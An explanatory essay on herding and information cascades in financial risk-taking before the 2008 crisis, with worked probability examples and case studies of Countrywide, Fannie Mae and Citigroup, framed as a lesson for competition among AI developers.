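# Herding in risk acceptance before the 2008 financial crisis, and what it implies for AI races

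## How one firm's risk-taking can become another firm's evidence

Herding in risk acceptance occurs when firms take on a risk because other firms have already taken it, whatever their reason for following. A firm accepts a risk when it decides that the risk is low enough, or pays well enough, to go ahead. The best-known case of herding is the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis. American lenders wrote large numbers of subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit records. Banks turned the mortgages into securities, and investors around the world bought them, often with borrowed money. When house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying, losses spread throughout the financial system. In September 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and the US government rescued the giant insurer American International Group.

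Before the 2008 crisis, competing firms made much the same bets. A bank that watches three rivals buy a security may conclude that they checked it and found it sound. Another may think the security is poor but buy it anyway because its customers would otherwise go elsewhere. The two purchases look identical from outside, but better information would help the first bank and do little for the second. Companies building the most capable AI models face a similar choice whenever a rival releases a system whose dangers are still uncertain.

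### From a mortgage to an investor's portfolio

Before 2008, mortgage lenders often sold loans soon after making them. Banks bought thousands of these loans, pooled them, and sold securities that paid investors from the borrowers' monthly instalments, a process called securitisation. A rating agency, paid by the bank, graded each security for its chance of loss. The bank could choose the agency that offered the most favourable grade, a practice known as rating shopping. The buyers were pension funds, insurers and other banks, and they often relied on the grade.

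A simple example shows how poor loans could yield a security with a top grade. Suppose a bank pools 100 mortgages of $100,000 each, $10 million in all, and sells claims on the pool in slices, or tranches, that take losses in a fixed order. The bottom tranche, worth $0.5 million, takes the first losses. The middle tranche, worth $1.5 million, takes the next. The top tranche, worth $8 million, loses nothing until the other two are wiped out. If selling the house recovers half the loan, each default costs $50,000. Ten defaults then wipe out the bottom tranche. Thirty leave the middle tranche with a third of its value, and the top tranche loses money only after the fortieth.

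Banks then repeated the process by building collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities made from tranches of other securities. Suppose a bank buys the middle tranches of ten pools like this one for a total of $15 million, and sells a top slice of $10.5 million that bears losses only after the first $4.5 million. If a local downturn wipes out the middle tranches of three pools, the CDO loses $4.5 million and the top slice loses nothing. If house prices fall everywhere and all ten pools have thirty defaults, each middle tranche loses $1 million. The CDO then loses $10 million and its top slice loses $5.5 million, over half its value, even though none of the ten pools' own top tranches has lost anything. Banks called the slice of a CDO that took losses last the super senior tranche, and until August 2007 they treated it as almost free of risk, which was right only if the pools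 were very unlikely to fail together.

An investor at the end of the chain had little chance of checking that. The lender could find out whether a borrower had a job, while the investor had a letter grade. Buyers along the chain mostly received earlier decisions (this loan was approved, this pool was bought, this tranche got the top grade) and much less of the evidence behind them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US panel that investigated the crisis, found that institutions had traded mortgage securities that "they never examined, did not care to examine, or knew to be defective", and that major firms and investors had relied blindly on the rating agencies. Buyers who never examined a security may have been trusting somebody else's judgement, but that doesn't explain why others bought securities they knew to be defective.

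Banks had borrowed so heavily that modest losses could wipe out their capital. Leverage is a firm's assets divided by its own capital. A bank with $30 of assets, $29 of it borrowed, has a leverage of 30 to 1, and a fall of about 3.3% in the value of its assets wipes out the remaining dollar. In good years, leverage raises returns. If assets earn 5% and borrowing costs 4%, a bank at 10 to 1 makes 14% a year on its capital and a bank at 30 to 1 makes 34%. The more cautious bank therefore looks worse every year until prices drop. If they drop by 3.3%, it loses a third of its capital, while its rival loses everything. The big investment banks also borrowed much of their money overnight, so lenders could refuse to renew the loans the next morning. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission remarked that too many firms seemed to have been "thinking alike", a phrase that could describe several different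 things.

### How a cascade starts

An information cascade is a run of identical choices in which each firm sets aside its own evidence because earlier choices seem to outweigh it. A cascade can form even if nobody is foolish or greedy. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates this with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people arrive one after another. All of them start out thinking A is slightly more likely to be better, 51% to 49%. Each also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A.

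The second person can work out what the first one's tip was. It cancels her own, so she falls back on the 51% and goes to A as well. She would have gone there whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was in. All hundred end up at A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own tip regardless of the first person's choice, the third would have chosen B, and so would everybody after that. Banerjee calls the harm she does to the people behind her by going to A the herd externality. People who did not yet know their places in the queue might therefore all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

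In the same year, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) independently built the version that most later work uses, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In their model, people decide in turn whether to adopt or reject something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has private evidence, from her own tests or data, that is right with some probability *p* above one half. Each sees earlier people's decisions but not their evidence. A later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), gives names to the first three people in the model.

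Ann has only her own evidence, so she follows it. Suppose she adopts. Bob can infer that her evidence was good. If his is good too, he adopts. If his is bad, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he also adopts. Carol, who is third, knows that Ann's evidence was certainly good and that Bob's was more likely good than not. Together these outweigh one piece of bad evidence, so Carol adopts whatever her own evidence is. Others therefore learn nothing about her evidence from her choice. Dan, who is next, is in the same position as she was, so he adopts too, as does everyone after him. If Ann and Bob had made opposite choices, their evidence would have cancelled out and Carol would have followed her own, as Ann did. In general, a cascade begins as soon as one choice has been made two more times than the other.

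Cascades form quickly. Even when each person's private evidence is barely better than a coin toss, a cascade has formed after two people about 75% of the time, and the chance that the tenth person is still outside one is about 0.1%. Cascades are also often wrong. If each person's evidence is right with probability *p*, the probability of ending in the correct cascade is *p*(*p* + 1) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²). When *p* is 70%, that comes to 75%, about five percentage points better than if each person had decided alone. If people could see one another's evidence, and not just their choices, later arrivals would almost certainly choose correctly. The result also depends on the order in which people arrive. If two good signals come before two bad ones, everyone adopts, but if the bad ones come first, everyone rejects.

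### Three firms and a product that may be unsafe

Unlike Ann and Bob, firms that launch risky products usually start out believing that the product is probably safe, and they want much better than even odds of safety before going ahead. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of being unsafe, so the odds of unsafe to safe are 1 to 9. Each firm runs a private test that is right 70% of the time, whether the product is safe or unsafe, and launches only if it then puts the chance that the product is unsafe below 5%.

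An unsafe product gets a "safe" result 30% of the time and a safe product gets one 70% of the time, so a "safe" result multiplies the odds of harm by 3/7 and an "unsafe" result multiplies them by 7/3. For the first firm, a "safe" result moves the odds from 1:9 to 1:21, a 4.5% chance of harm, and it launches. An "unsafe" result would have raised the chance to 20.6%, and it would have refused. The second firm can therefore infer the first firm's test result from its choice and use the updated odds as its own starting point.

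| What the firm has seen | Its own test | Odds, unsafe to safe | Chance of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | safe | 1 : 21 | 4.5% | launch |
| Nothing | unsafe | 7 : 27 | 20.6% | refuse |
| One launch | safe | 1 : 49 | 2.0% | launch |
| One launch | unsafe | 1 : 9 | 10.0% | refuse |
| Two launches | safe | 3 : 343 | 0.9% | launch |
| Two launches | unsafe | 1 : 21 | 4.5% | launch |
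| One refusal | safe | 1 : 9 | 10.0% | refuse |
| One refusal | unsafe | 49 : 81 | 37.7% | refuse |

The cascade starts with the third firm. It infers from the first two launches that both earlier tests came back "safe", which leaves a 2% chance of harm. Its own "unsafe" result raises that to 4.5%, which is still below the launch threshold, so it launches despite its own test, as does every firm after it.

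A single refusal is enough to make every later firm refuse. If the first firm refuses, the second knows of one "unsafe" result, and even a "safe" result of its own only brings the chance of harm back to 10%, which is still above the 5% bar. The second firm therefore refuses whatever it finds, and so does every firm after it. Refusals spread more easily than decisions to go ahead because the chance of harm starts above the bar, so a firm needs evidence of safety only if it is to go ahead.

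Suppose the product is unsafe, and call the chance of a launch cascade *x*. The first firm must get a misleading "safe" result (probability 0.3); otherwise it refuses and no launch cascade follows. If the second firm also gets a misleading result (0.3), the cascade begins. If it gets a correct one (0.7), it refuses, the two results cancel, and the third firm starts again from 10%. So *x* = 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7*x*), which gives *x* = 0.09/0.79, or 11.4%. The same calculation for a safe product gives 0.49/0.79, or 62%, so in the other 38% of cases the industry settles on refusing a safe product.

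The 11.4% chance is lower than the 30% chance that a single firm relying only on its own test would launch an unsafe product. In that sense, watching rivals makes each firm safer. But when a cascade goes wrong, every firm in it makes the same mistake, which would rarely happen if the firms decided separately. Later launches also add no evidence, because only the first two reflected a test result. After ten launches in a row, the chance of harm is still 2% (1 in 50), but someone who mistook them for ten clean tests would put it at about 1 in 43,000.

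Small changes in the set-up have large effects. If firms loosen the bar from 5% to 12%, a single launch is enough to make all the others follow, and the chance that the whole industry launches an unsafe product rises from 11.4% to 38%. A better-informed leader can also make things worse. If the first firm has a test that is right 85% of the time, the second firm follows the first firm's decision regardless of its own test result. Unsafe products then get through 15% of the time, more often than when all the tests were equally mediocre, though safe products also get through more often (85%). According to the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people who are thought to know a little more than others, called fashion leaders, can start a cascade on their own, and the knowledge of everyone after them goes unused.

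Cascades are also fragile, because a single public test can end one. Suppose that after the ten launches a regulator publishes a test, no better than any firm's, with the result "unsafe". The chance of harm rises from 2% back to 4.5%. If an eleventh firm's own test also comes out "unsafe", the chance rises to 10% and the firm refuses to launch.

Two conditions affect how well these models fit real firms. The first is whether firms must choose between a few distinct options. A bank that settles on a leverage of 24 when its rivals are at 30 reveals some of its doubts, and the survey finds that when firms can adjust by degrees, their choices generally keep revealing what they know and no cascade forms. (Banerjee's own model is an exception, because it rewards only the exactly right choice.) A cascade therefore probably explains yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to offer a type of mortgage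 or release a product, better than it explains how much a bank borrows. The second condition is whether firms must pay for their own evidence, since the survey notes that people who must do so are more inclined to copy. An investor who can read a credit rating for free has little reason to pay someone to go through a hundred loan files.

### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have run this game many times with paid volunteers, using a design from *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997). An experimenter picks one of two urns out of sight. Participants take turns privately seeing a draw from that urn and then announcing which urn they think it is, and they earn money for a correct guess. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made it rational to join one. So the mechanism does occur, at least when people know the odds and have nothing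 at stake beyond the payment.

People also follow others less than the theory implies. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments on this and found that when following others was the better bet, participants failed to do so more than half the time. To maximize their chance of winning, they should have dropped their own evidence as soon as it was more likely wrong than right, but the average participant waited until the odds against it were above two to one.

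Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected that Weizsäcker had calculated the best choice from the draws that happened to occur, although participants knew the urns' true odds. They redid the calculation on 30,683 decisions, with some changes to the set of experiments, and found a milder form of the same bias. Participants followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and in those cases they earned 87% of what perfect play would have earned.

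More recent experiments have found that some people also follow others too much. The standard game detects this less easily than too little following, because following is the right move in most rounds after the first few. In *Lone wolf or herd animal?*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) made participants choose between a fresh private clue and a look at what others had guessed the round before, and varied which was worth more. About 63% usually chose the more valuable one, about 19% nearly always took the private clue even when it was worth less, and about 17% nearly always looked at the others' guesses. The paper also lists four other recent experiments in which participants could follow too much, and all four found that some did. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites field experiments at the Chicago Board of Trade in which financial professionals followed others' mistaken choices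 over their own signals.

It is uncertain how far this applies to a bank's risk committee. Unlike laboratory participants, a bank with five years of data on a new kind of mortgage doesn't know exactly how good its evidence is, which might make it readier to defer to other firms. Still, the experiments suggest that people tend to rely on what they have seen for themselves. When a whole industry appears to have ignored its own bad test results, the firms may have had a motive that the urn game leaves out.

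### Other reasons to do what a rival does

We cannot tell from choices alone which motive was at work. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Çelen and Kariv (2004) addressed this problem by recording what participants believed as well as what they chose. For firms, the equivalent evidence of belief is internal email, risk reports and testimony. A firm in a cascade believes the risk is acceptable because of what it thinks its rivals know.

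A firm may also match its rivals because it fears losing business, without taking their choices as evidence of safety. If a lender turns down a risky loan, the broker takes it, and perhaps many later ones, to another lender. A bank that sits out a boom may lose its traders to banks that are paying larger bonuses. Such a firm would match its rivals even if it learned that they had run no tests. It would also welcome a rule that stopped every firm at once, whereas a firm in a cascade would see no need for the rule because it believes the product is safe. The two kinds of firm also respond differently to bad news. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when people gain by matching others, or suffer for not doing so, conformity grows stronger as more people join, so small shocks do not end it. A cascade remains fragile however long it has lasted. If firms carry on through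 a series of modestly bad public reports, that counts against a cascade.

The two motives can also reinforce each other. In the three-firm example, the second firm might launch despite an "unsafe" test only because it is losing customers. If the third firm knows this, it will ignore that launch, and after an "unsafe" test of its own it will put the risk at 10% and hold back. If it doesn't know, it will take the launch as evidence of a clean test, put the risk at 4.5% despite its own "unsafe" result, and go ahead, even though the second firm's decision had nothing to do with safety.

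Reputation gives managers a separate reason to stay close to one another, which Banerjee's diners don't have. In reputational herding, managers follow others because they are punished more for being wrong alone than for being wrong together. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1931 that a "sound" banker is one who goes under in the conventional way alongside his colleagues, so that nobody can really blame him, rather than one who foresees the danger and avoids it. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled this idea in 1990. As Banerjee summarises it, their managers are rewarded for convincing an employer that they are right, and cannot tell whether their own information is any good. A manager who copies the one before him looks able, and two managers are enough to produce a herd.

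Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, tested a related incentive in the laboratory by rewarding participants for conforming to others, and saw substantial cascades. Reputational herding depends on the audience. If managers would choose differently with their own money, or where no one could compare them with their peers, then concern for reputation is driving their choices. It also helps to compare what happened to people who were wrong along with others and people who were wrong alone. In a pure cascade, none of these differences should affect what people choose.

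Firms may also make the same choice without following one another. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that financial institutions and rating agencies had relied on mathematical models to predict risk, in place of judgement. If ten firms estimate mortgage losses with similar models and the same few years of rising house prices, they will reach the same answer independently. This is not strictly herding, but it can be more dangerous. When all the firms in the worked example share one test, an unsafe product gets past all of them 30% of the time, against 11.4% in the cascade. Timing and access to rivals' choices can help distinguish the two cases. Firms with a common model would have made the same choice without seeing what their rivals did. A cascade depends on firms seeing those choices, and firms that move early should look more hesitant than those that move late.

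Finally, a firm may take the same risks as its rivals because it expects a rescue. If a government will save banks that fail together but not one that fails alone, holding the same position as other banks protects a firm even if it doesn't believe the risk is low. The firm should then care about how many rivals hold that position and how large they are, but hardly at all about how much they know. In a cascade, by contrast, one well-informed rival can influence a firm more than a dozen that are copying others.

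## How Countrywide and Fannie Mae matched rivals' mortgages

Countrywide Financial, a California company that became the biggest mortgage lender in the United States, is the clearest example of a firm copying its rivals' products. For many years it specialised in fairly safe loans that government-sponsored agencies insured or guaranteed, but it later expanded into subprime and other risky mortgages. It lost $1.6 billion in the second half of 2007, and Bank of America bought it in July 2008.

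In June 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator that polices what companies tell investors, charged three former Countrywide executives with fraud: Angelo Mozilo, the chief executive; David Sambol, the president; and Eric Sieracki, the chief financial officer. All three denied wrongdoing and settled before trial, so no court tested the SEC's account of what happened inside the company.

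### The matching strategy

A lender's underwriting guidelines are its rules for which loans it will make, such as the lowest credit score it accepts and the proof of income it wants. The SEC (2009) alleged that Countrywide widened its guidelines to match any product a competitor offered, which people inside the company called the "supermarket" strategy. The complaint, which also called this a "matching strategy", alleged that Countrywide matched even the loans of lenders that dealt mainly in subprime. Khuzami (2009), the SEC's enforcement director, said at the news conference announcing fraud charges against former Countrywide executives that the company matched competitors' loans even when they fell outside its own written guidelines at the time.

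A lender that matches all its rivals' concessions can end up with riskier terms than any of them. Suppose one lender asks for no proof of income but wants 20% down. A second asks for no down payment but checks every payslip. A third takes borrowers with very poor credit scores but wants both a down payment and payslips. Each relaxes one requirement and compensates elsewhere. A lender that matches all three and lets borrowers combine the concessions will make loans that none of the others would make.

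Khuzami quoted a warning from Countrywide's own chief credit risk officer that the supermarket strategy had left the company with a "composite of the riskiest products" offered by its competitors. Khuzami also alleged that Countrywide made loans that combined risks such as reduced documentation, subprime credit scores, and second mortgages in place of a down payment.

Matching any product on the market is a cruder rule than the one firms follow in an information cascade, where a single early refusal can lead every other firm to refuse. A lender that matches will keep offering a loan as long as one reckless competitor does, no matter how many others refuse.

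Countrywide could also make exceptions for loans that broke even its loosened guidelines. The SEC alleged that by the end of 2006 the guidelines were as wide as they had ever been, and that Countrywide was making more and more loans as exceptions to them, even though exception loans defaulted at a higher rate. In a later court filing, which the Los Angeles Times (2010) quoted, the SEC alleged that this "exceptions" culture "started at the top" and that Mozilo had approved many loans that broke company policy.

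In some emails, however, Mozilo objected to departures from the lending guidelines. In March 2006 he wrote that subprime loans for the full value of a house were so dangerous that nobody should be allowed to deviate from the guidelines when making them. In April he complained that he had personally seen a serious lack of compliance. He may have objected to exceptions in general while approving individual ones, which would be a fairly common way for standards to slip.

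### What Mozilo thought of the loans

The SEC's most striking allegation concerns pay-option mortgages, adjustable-rate loans that let borrowers choose how much to pay each month, even if the payment didn't cover the interest. The lender added any unpaid interest to the debt.

Suppose a household borrows $300,000 at 7%. Interest comes to $1,750 a month, but the minimum payment is $1,000, so the debt grows by $750 in the first month and by a little more each month after that. Countrywide's loans capped the debt at 115% of the original amount, or $345,000 here. A household that always pays the minimum reaches that cap in about four years and four months. If it must then pay off the debt over the rest of a 30-year term, its payment jumps to about $2,400 a month.

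In September 2006 Mozilo wrote in an email that Countrywide was "flying blind" on how its pay-option loans would perform if unemployment rose and house prices fell. The SEC alleged that he thought the loans were so risky that he repeatedly urged the company to sell its entire portfolio of them. But according to Khuzami, Mozilo told an investor conference that the pay-option loan was a "sound investment" whose performance was well understood. The next day he emailed Sambol that there was evidence of borrowers lying on their applications, and that borrowers would reach the 115% cap sooner than expected.

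He was even harsher about subprime "80/20" loans. Borrowers put nothing down, taking one mortgage for 80% of the price and another for the remaining 20%. In April 2006 he wrote that he had never seen a more toxic product, and noted that some borrowers had credit scores below 400.

Mozilo seems to have thought that the 80/20 loan was bad and that nobody could tell how bad the pay-option loan was. A firm with so little evidence of its own might reasonably take comfort from what its rivals were doing, which is how a cascade would start. But if the emails mean what they appear to mean, Mozilo took no comfort from his rivals and wanted to get rid of the pay-option loans.

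The SEC alleged that Countrywide's motive was market share. Securitisation made it easier to pursue, because a lender could win a customer by making the loan and then pass the risk on to an investor. Countrywide could therefore want to make a mortgage that it did not want to own, as long as it could find buyers. But SEC (2009) also alleged that executives had been warned that the riskier loans might eventually become hard to sell.

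Countrywide described its lending differently to investors. Its annual report for 2006 called its pay-option loans "prudently underwritten", and the SEC alleged that the executives falsely presented the company as a mainly prime lender that had avoided its competitors' excesses. An investor who believed this would have treated each new Countrywide loan as a sign that an experienced lender had checked the borrower and was satisfied. So Countrywide could have set off a cascade among buyers of its loans without being in one itself.

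According to the SEC, Mozilo also exercised more than 5.1 million stock options between November 2006 and August 2007 and sold the shares for nearly $140 million. The sales are weak evidence of what he believed, because an executive in his late sixties has other reasons to sell. Mozilo said he was putting his family's finances in order, and his lawyer said the sales followed written plans that professionals had reviewed and approved.

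The defendants' lawyers suggested that the SEC had taken the emails out of context, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC suit accuses Mozilo of fraud*. David Siegel, for Mozilo, said that the market understood the mix and risks of Countrywide's loans and its underwriting standards. Sambol's lawyer pointed to detailed disclosures of credit risk, and Sieracki's said that her client had lost money on Countrywide's stock like everyone else. The lawyers were answering the charge that the three men misled investors, and in the statements that the newspaper printed, none of them disputed that Countrywide had matched its rivals' products. If Siegel was right, investors knew the risks when they bought the loans, and their reasons for buying them would still need to be explained.

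SEC (2010) announced the settlement that October. Mozilo agreed to a $22.5 million penalty, then the largest any senior executive of a public company had paid in an SEC settlement. He also agreed to give up another $45 million in gains and accepted a permanent ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company. Sambol agreed to pay $5.52 million and accepted a three-year ban. Sieracki agreed to pay $130,000 and accepted a one-year ban from practising before the SEC. None of them admitted or denied the allegations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Angelo Mozilo, other former Countrywide execs settle fraud charges*, the trial had been due to start the following week, and Bank of America and Countrywide's insurers were to cover Mozilo's $45 million.

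The evidence for Countrywide's motive therefore consists mainly of emails and warnings that one side in a lawsuit selected. It is still unusually direct, since few firms leave behind a chief executive's written opinion that a product they are selling is poison. Paul Muolo, a trade-paper editor who had interviewed Mozilo repeatedly over 20 years, gave a more personal explanation. He said Mozilo became fixated on competing with Roland Arnall, whose company Ameriquest was a big subprime lender, and followed him into the business out of ego and ambition. If he was right, Mozilo was also following a rival for reasons unrelated to what the rival knew.

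### Fannie Mae's slower decision

Fannie Mae, which took more of Countrywide's mortgages than any other company, had its own doubts about the new loans. It is a congressionally chartered company that buys mortgages from lenders, or guarantees them for a fee, so that the lenders can make more loans. Freddie Mac is its smaller competitor. For a long time lenders had few other places to take their loans, so Fannie Mae's standards largely determined what an ordinary American mortgage looked like. Then Wall Street firms began buying the loans that Fannie Mae wouldn't buy.

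In June 2005 Tom Lund, a Fannie Mae executive, gave a presentation called "Strategic Crossroads" that set out the company's dilemma, which was whether to take part in the new market or hold back from it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later used the presentation as evidence at a hearing. In March 2010 its staff interviewed Daniel Mudd, Fannie Mae's former chief executive, about that choice, and *Memorandum for the Record* (Morain, 2010) paraphrases his answers.

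Mudd denied that Fannie Mae had suddenly changed direction. He said managers regularly compared the company with the market. If the market was doing much more of some product, they asked how big the gap was, what caused it and how Fannie Mae might enter. They thus treated a difference from the market as something to explain. The products included subprime loans, interest-only loans and "Alt-A" loans, which fell short of the usual standard in some way, often because the borrower had given less proof of income.

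Mudd recalled that Fannie Mae's market share fell from the mid-50s to the mid-to-high 20s per cent in this period. He said he didn't regard market share as a primary measure in itself, but thought it showed whether the company still mattered to its customers.

Managers also debated why the business was leaving, which was probably the right question. Lenders might have been going elsewhere because Fannie Mae was slow or expensive, in which case it could learn from its rivals, or because the loans were bad, in which case good standards were supposed to turn them away. Market share would fall the same way in both cases. Mudd answered that it was a mix, which may well have been true but gave the company no way to know which loans to let go.

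Better data might have settled the question, but the products were too new to provide it. Fannie Mae used a model to calculate the guarantee fee that would cover a loan's risk, and Mudd acknowledged great uncertainty about whether the model's fees were right. To learn more, the company first bought securities backed by subprime loans, which gave it access to data on the loans, and thought it might later buy the loans themselves. Although this meant taking on risk in order to learn about it, the approach was more careful than Countrywide's alleged practice, and it suggests that Fannie Mae did not think its rivals' choices had settled the matter.

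Competition also pushed down the fees Fannie Mae charged for guaranteeing loans. The commission's staff had heard that in the summer of 2006 its fees for the newer kinds of loan were commonly lower than those its own model produced. Mudd recalled that managers had discussed the problem, and he agreed that the company sometimes charged less than the model fee because the market wouldn't bear more. He added that fees were higher on Alt-A loans than on ordinary ones, and that Fannie Mae bought extra mortgage insurance to cover them. Even so, Fannie Mae seems to have kept its estimate of the risk and sometimes accepted a lower fee than that estimate justified. If it had believed the market had found the loans to be safe, it would have revised the estimate.

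Customers also put pressure on Fannie Mae. Countrywide was its largest customer and its biggest source of Alt-A loans, and Mudd said Countrywide wanted Fannie Mae to compete across the whole range of products. He couldn't recall a particular conversation with Mozilo that the New York Times had reported in 2008. But he said lenders often told him that Fannie Mae would have to buy more kinds of loan to keep their business, and that they didn't need to make an explicit threat because there were so many other buyers.

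Together with the SEC's allegations, this suggests how one lender's loose terms could spread. A subprime specialist offers a loan, Countrywide matches it, and Countrywide then presses Fannie Mae to buy similar loans. This can happen without anyone believing that the loans are safe. But according to Mudd, some of the big lenders discouraged Fannie Mae from entering subprime, apparently because they feared it would take their borrowers or push down prices.

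Fannie Mae held back for a time, even though it and Freddie Mac were both losing market share to Wall Street. When Freddie Mac planned to buy more pay-option mortgages, a Fannie Mae executive named Kinney told American Banker that "sometimes leadership is not doing something" and that his company did not want to enable such risk-taking.

By mid-2007, Fannie Mae's management was describing the company as "remarkably risk-averse", and its strategic plan for 2007 to 2011 called for taking more mortgage credit risk. Management noted that credit losses over the past ten years came to $3.1 billion, against $44.2 billion of net income, and that banks' average loss rate on home loans was five times Fannie Mae's. But a quarter of those losses, about $775 million, had come in 2006 alone, three times the average for the other nine years. The figures also mostly reflected older, safer kinds of mortgage,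 so they were a poor guide to how the newer kinds would perform.

Fannie Mae's managers knew when they wrote the plan that competitors had suffered "major failures" in riskier lending. They said the company could safely do more of this lending only after it completed a new facility for passing the risk on to other investors, as its competitors could. Mudd told the commission's staff that the facility never went into operation. He also said the company began raising prices and tightening its rules in mid-2007, at about the time its managers were writing a plan to take more risk.

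### Were the housing goals to blame?

Another explanation for Fannie Mae's choices, which has little to do with rivals, is that the government pushed it and Freddie Mac into risky loans. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) set affordable-housing goals, which required a certain share of the mortgages the two companies bought to serve groups such as low- and moderate-income borrowers.

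*Government Housing Policies in the Lead-Up to the Financial Crisis* (Pinto, 2010) argues that such pressure had a long history. Pinto, who was Fannie Mae's chief credit officer in the late 1980s, describes how community groups blamed the two companies' strict standards for holding back lending in poorer neighbourhoods, and began meeting with the companies in about 1986 to ask for more flexible standards.

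Mudd's testimony gives this view some support. He said Fannie Mae could meet the main goal in the ordinary course of business while it was 50% or less, because the company bought such a large part of the market. As the goal rose towards 57%, the company had to seek out qualifying loans and sometimes accept lower returns on them. He said he had told HUD that the goals were too high and would make Fannie Mae take on more credit risk than it was comfortable with. Subprime securities were attractive partly because many of the loans behind them counted towards the goals.

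But Mudd also said that some of the riskier products turned out to work against the goals. This could happen because HUD measured the goals as a share of everything the company bought. Suppose Fannie Mae has bought 100 loans, of which 57 qualify, and then buys ten Alt-A loans, of which four qualify. Now 61 of its 110 loans qualify, or 55.5%, so it misses a 57% goal that it was meeting before. A company buying risky loans only to satisfy HUD would have avoided that purchase.

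Housing goals also can't easily explain why the Wall Street firms that took Fannie Mae's business bought risky loans. Those firms had no such goals to meet, and they were buying the loans in volume before Fannie Mae decided to follow. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's majority concluded that the goals had contributed only marginally to Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's part in risky lending.

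The two motives are difficult to separate because they often led to the same decision. American Banker's *GSEs Accepting Higher Risks to Gain Housing Goal Credits* reported that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were dropping a requirement that borrowers in some programmes contribute at least $500 of their own money, and attributed the looser standards both to lost market share and to the housing goals. The commission's staff read Mudd passages from FHFA (2008), written by the regulator that put Fannie Mae under government control that September. In them, the regulator also blamed decisions made to increase market share, raise revenue and meet housing goals, and said that managers had relied on outdated models.

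Mudd declined to rank the reasons. He could have shifted responsibility to the government by blaming the goals, so his description of the move as a business decision with a mission component deserves some weight. The goals probably affected which loans Fannie Mae bought and made some of them more attractive, but competition better explains why the company was at a crossroads in 2005.

### Lending standards where new competitors arrived

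Countrywide and Fannie Mae were only two companies, and unusually large ones. In *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (2012), Giovanni Dell'Ariccia, Deniz Igan and Luc Laeven looked for a similar pattern across the American mortgage market. They measured lenders' standards by how often they turned applicants down, using the records of individual loan applications that lenders must report to the government. Refusal rates can also fall because better borrowers are applying, so the study adjusted for differences in borrowers and local economies.

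Standards fell more in places where lending and house prices had grown faster, and where lenders sold on more of their loans. Lenders already in an area also loosened their standards when large new competitors entered. This makes it less likely that one chief executive's ambition alone explains what happened at Countrywide.

It is harder to say how much of the loosening the newcomers caused, because they presumably chose where to expand and may have preferred places where standards were about to fall anyway. The application records also don't show why the established lenders reacted as they did. A lender might have approved more loans because it took a newcomer's arrival as a sign that local borrowers were sound, or because it was afraid of losing customers.

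## What Citigroup's chief executive meant by the music

Loan records can't show why lenders loosened their standards together, but Charles Prince, who ran Citigroup from 2003 to 2007, gave reasons for following rivals. Citigroup was one of the world's largest banks, with about $2 trillion of assets. In July 2007 Prince told the Financial Times that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance", and added that Citigroup was still dancing. He was talking about loans to private-equity firms, which buy companies mostly with borrowed money, though people often quote the line as if it were about subprime mortgages.

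Prince gave the interview in Japan on Monday 9 July, according to a New York Times item that Popik reproduces in *We have to dance until the music stops*. As Time reported, Citigroup was one of the biggest lenders for private-equity deals, and Prince denied that it was pulling back. He said the party would end at some point, but that there was too much liquidity, or money available to invest, for the turmoil in subprime mortgages to disrupt it. When the music did stop, he said, things would be "complicated". The danger was already in the newspapers when Prince made the remark. Naked Capitalism's *Musical Chairs Theory of Markets* (2007) quotes more of the article, which mentioned growing fears that rising interest rates and loose lending standards could cause a downturn in such lending.

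### How buyout lending worked

In a leveraged buyout, a private-equity firm borrows most of the money to buy a company, and the company repays the debt out of its earnings. A bank agrees in advance to provide the loan, charges a fee, and then tries to sell the loan to investors. Suppose a firm buys a company for $1 billion, using $300 million of its own money and a $700 million loan, on which the bank charges a 2% fee, or $14 million. If investors buy the whole loan at full price, the bank keeps the fee and has little left at risk. If they will pay only 95 cents on the dollar, the bank loses $35 million on the sale, or $21 million after the fee.

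A bank financing a private-equity deal can protect itself by charging more interest, lending less relative to the company's earnings, or setting conditions that let it step in early if those earnings fall. But each protection makes its offer less attractive, and a private-equity firm with a big deal can go to another bank. In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), Prince said that competition had led banks to accept terms that were very good for the private-equity firms and quite bad for the lenders. He gave no figures and didn't say which terms had weakened most.

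The market turned about two weeks after his remark. According to Naked Capitalism's *Financial Times on State of LBO Finance* (2007), the big banks gave up trying to sell about $20 billion of debt for the buyouts of Chrysler, the American carmaker, and Alliance Boots, a British pharmacy group, and had to keep the loans. Calculated Risk's *Citi Music Stops Prince Visits* (2007) reported that by October, Citigroup expected to lose $1.4 billion before tax on its buyout loans, even after counting its fees, and $1.3 billion on subprime securities that it was holding to repackage.

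### Why Prince would not stop alone

Prince told the commission's staff in March 2010 that it had been impossible for any one big bank to stop making these loans by itself. He also couldn't call the heads of the other banks and agree to stop together, because lawyers would have told him he could go to jail for it. The remaining option was the regulators, and he had already asked them to step in.

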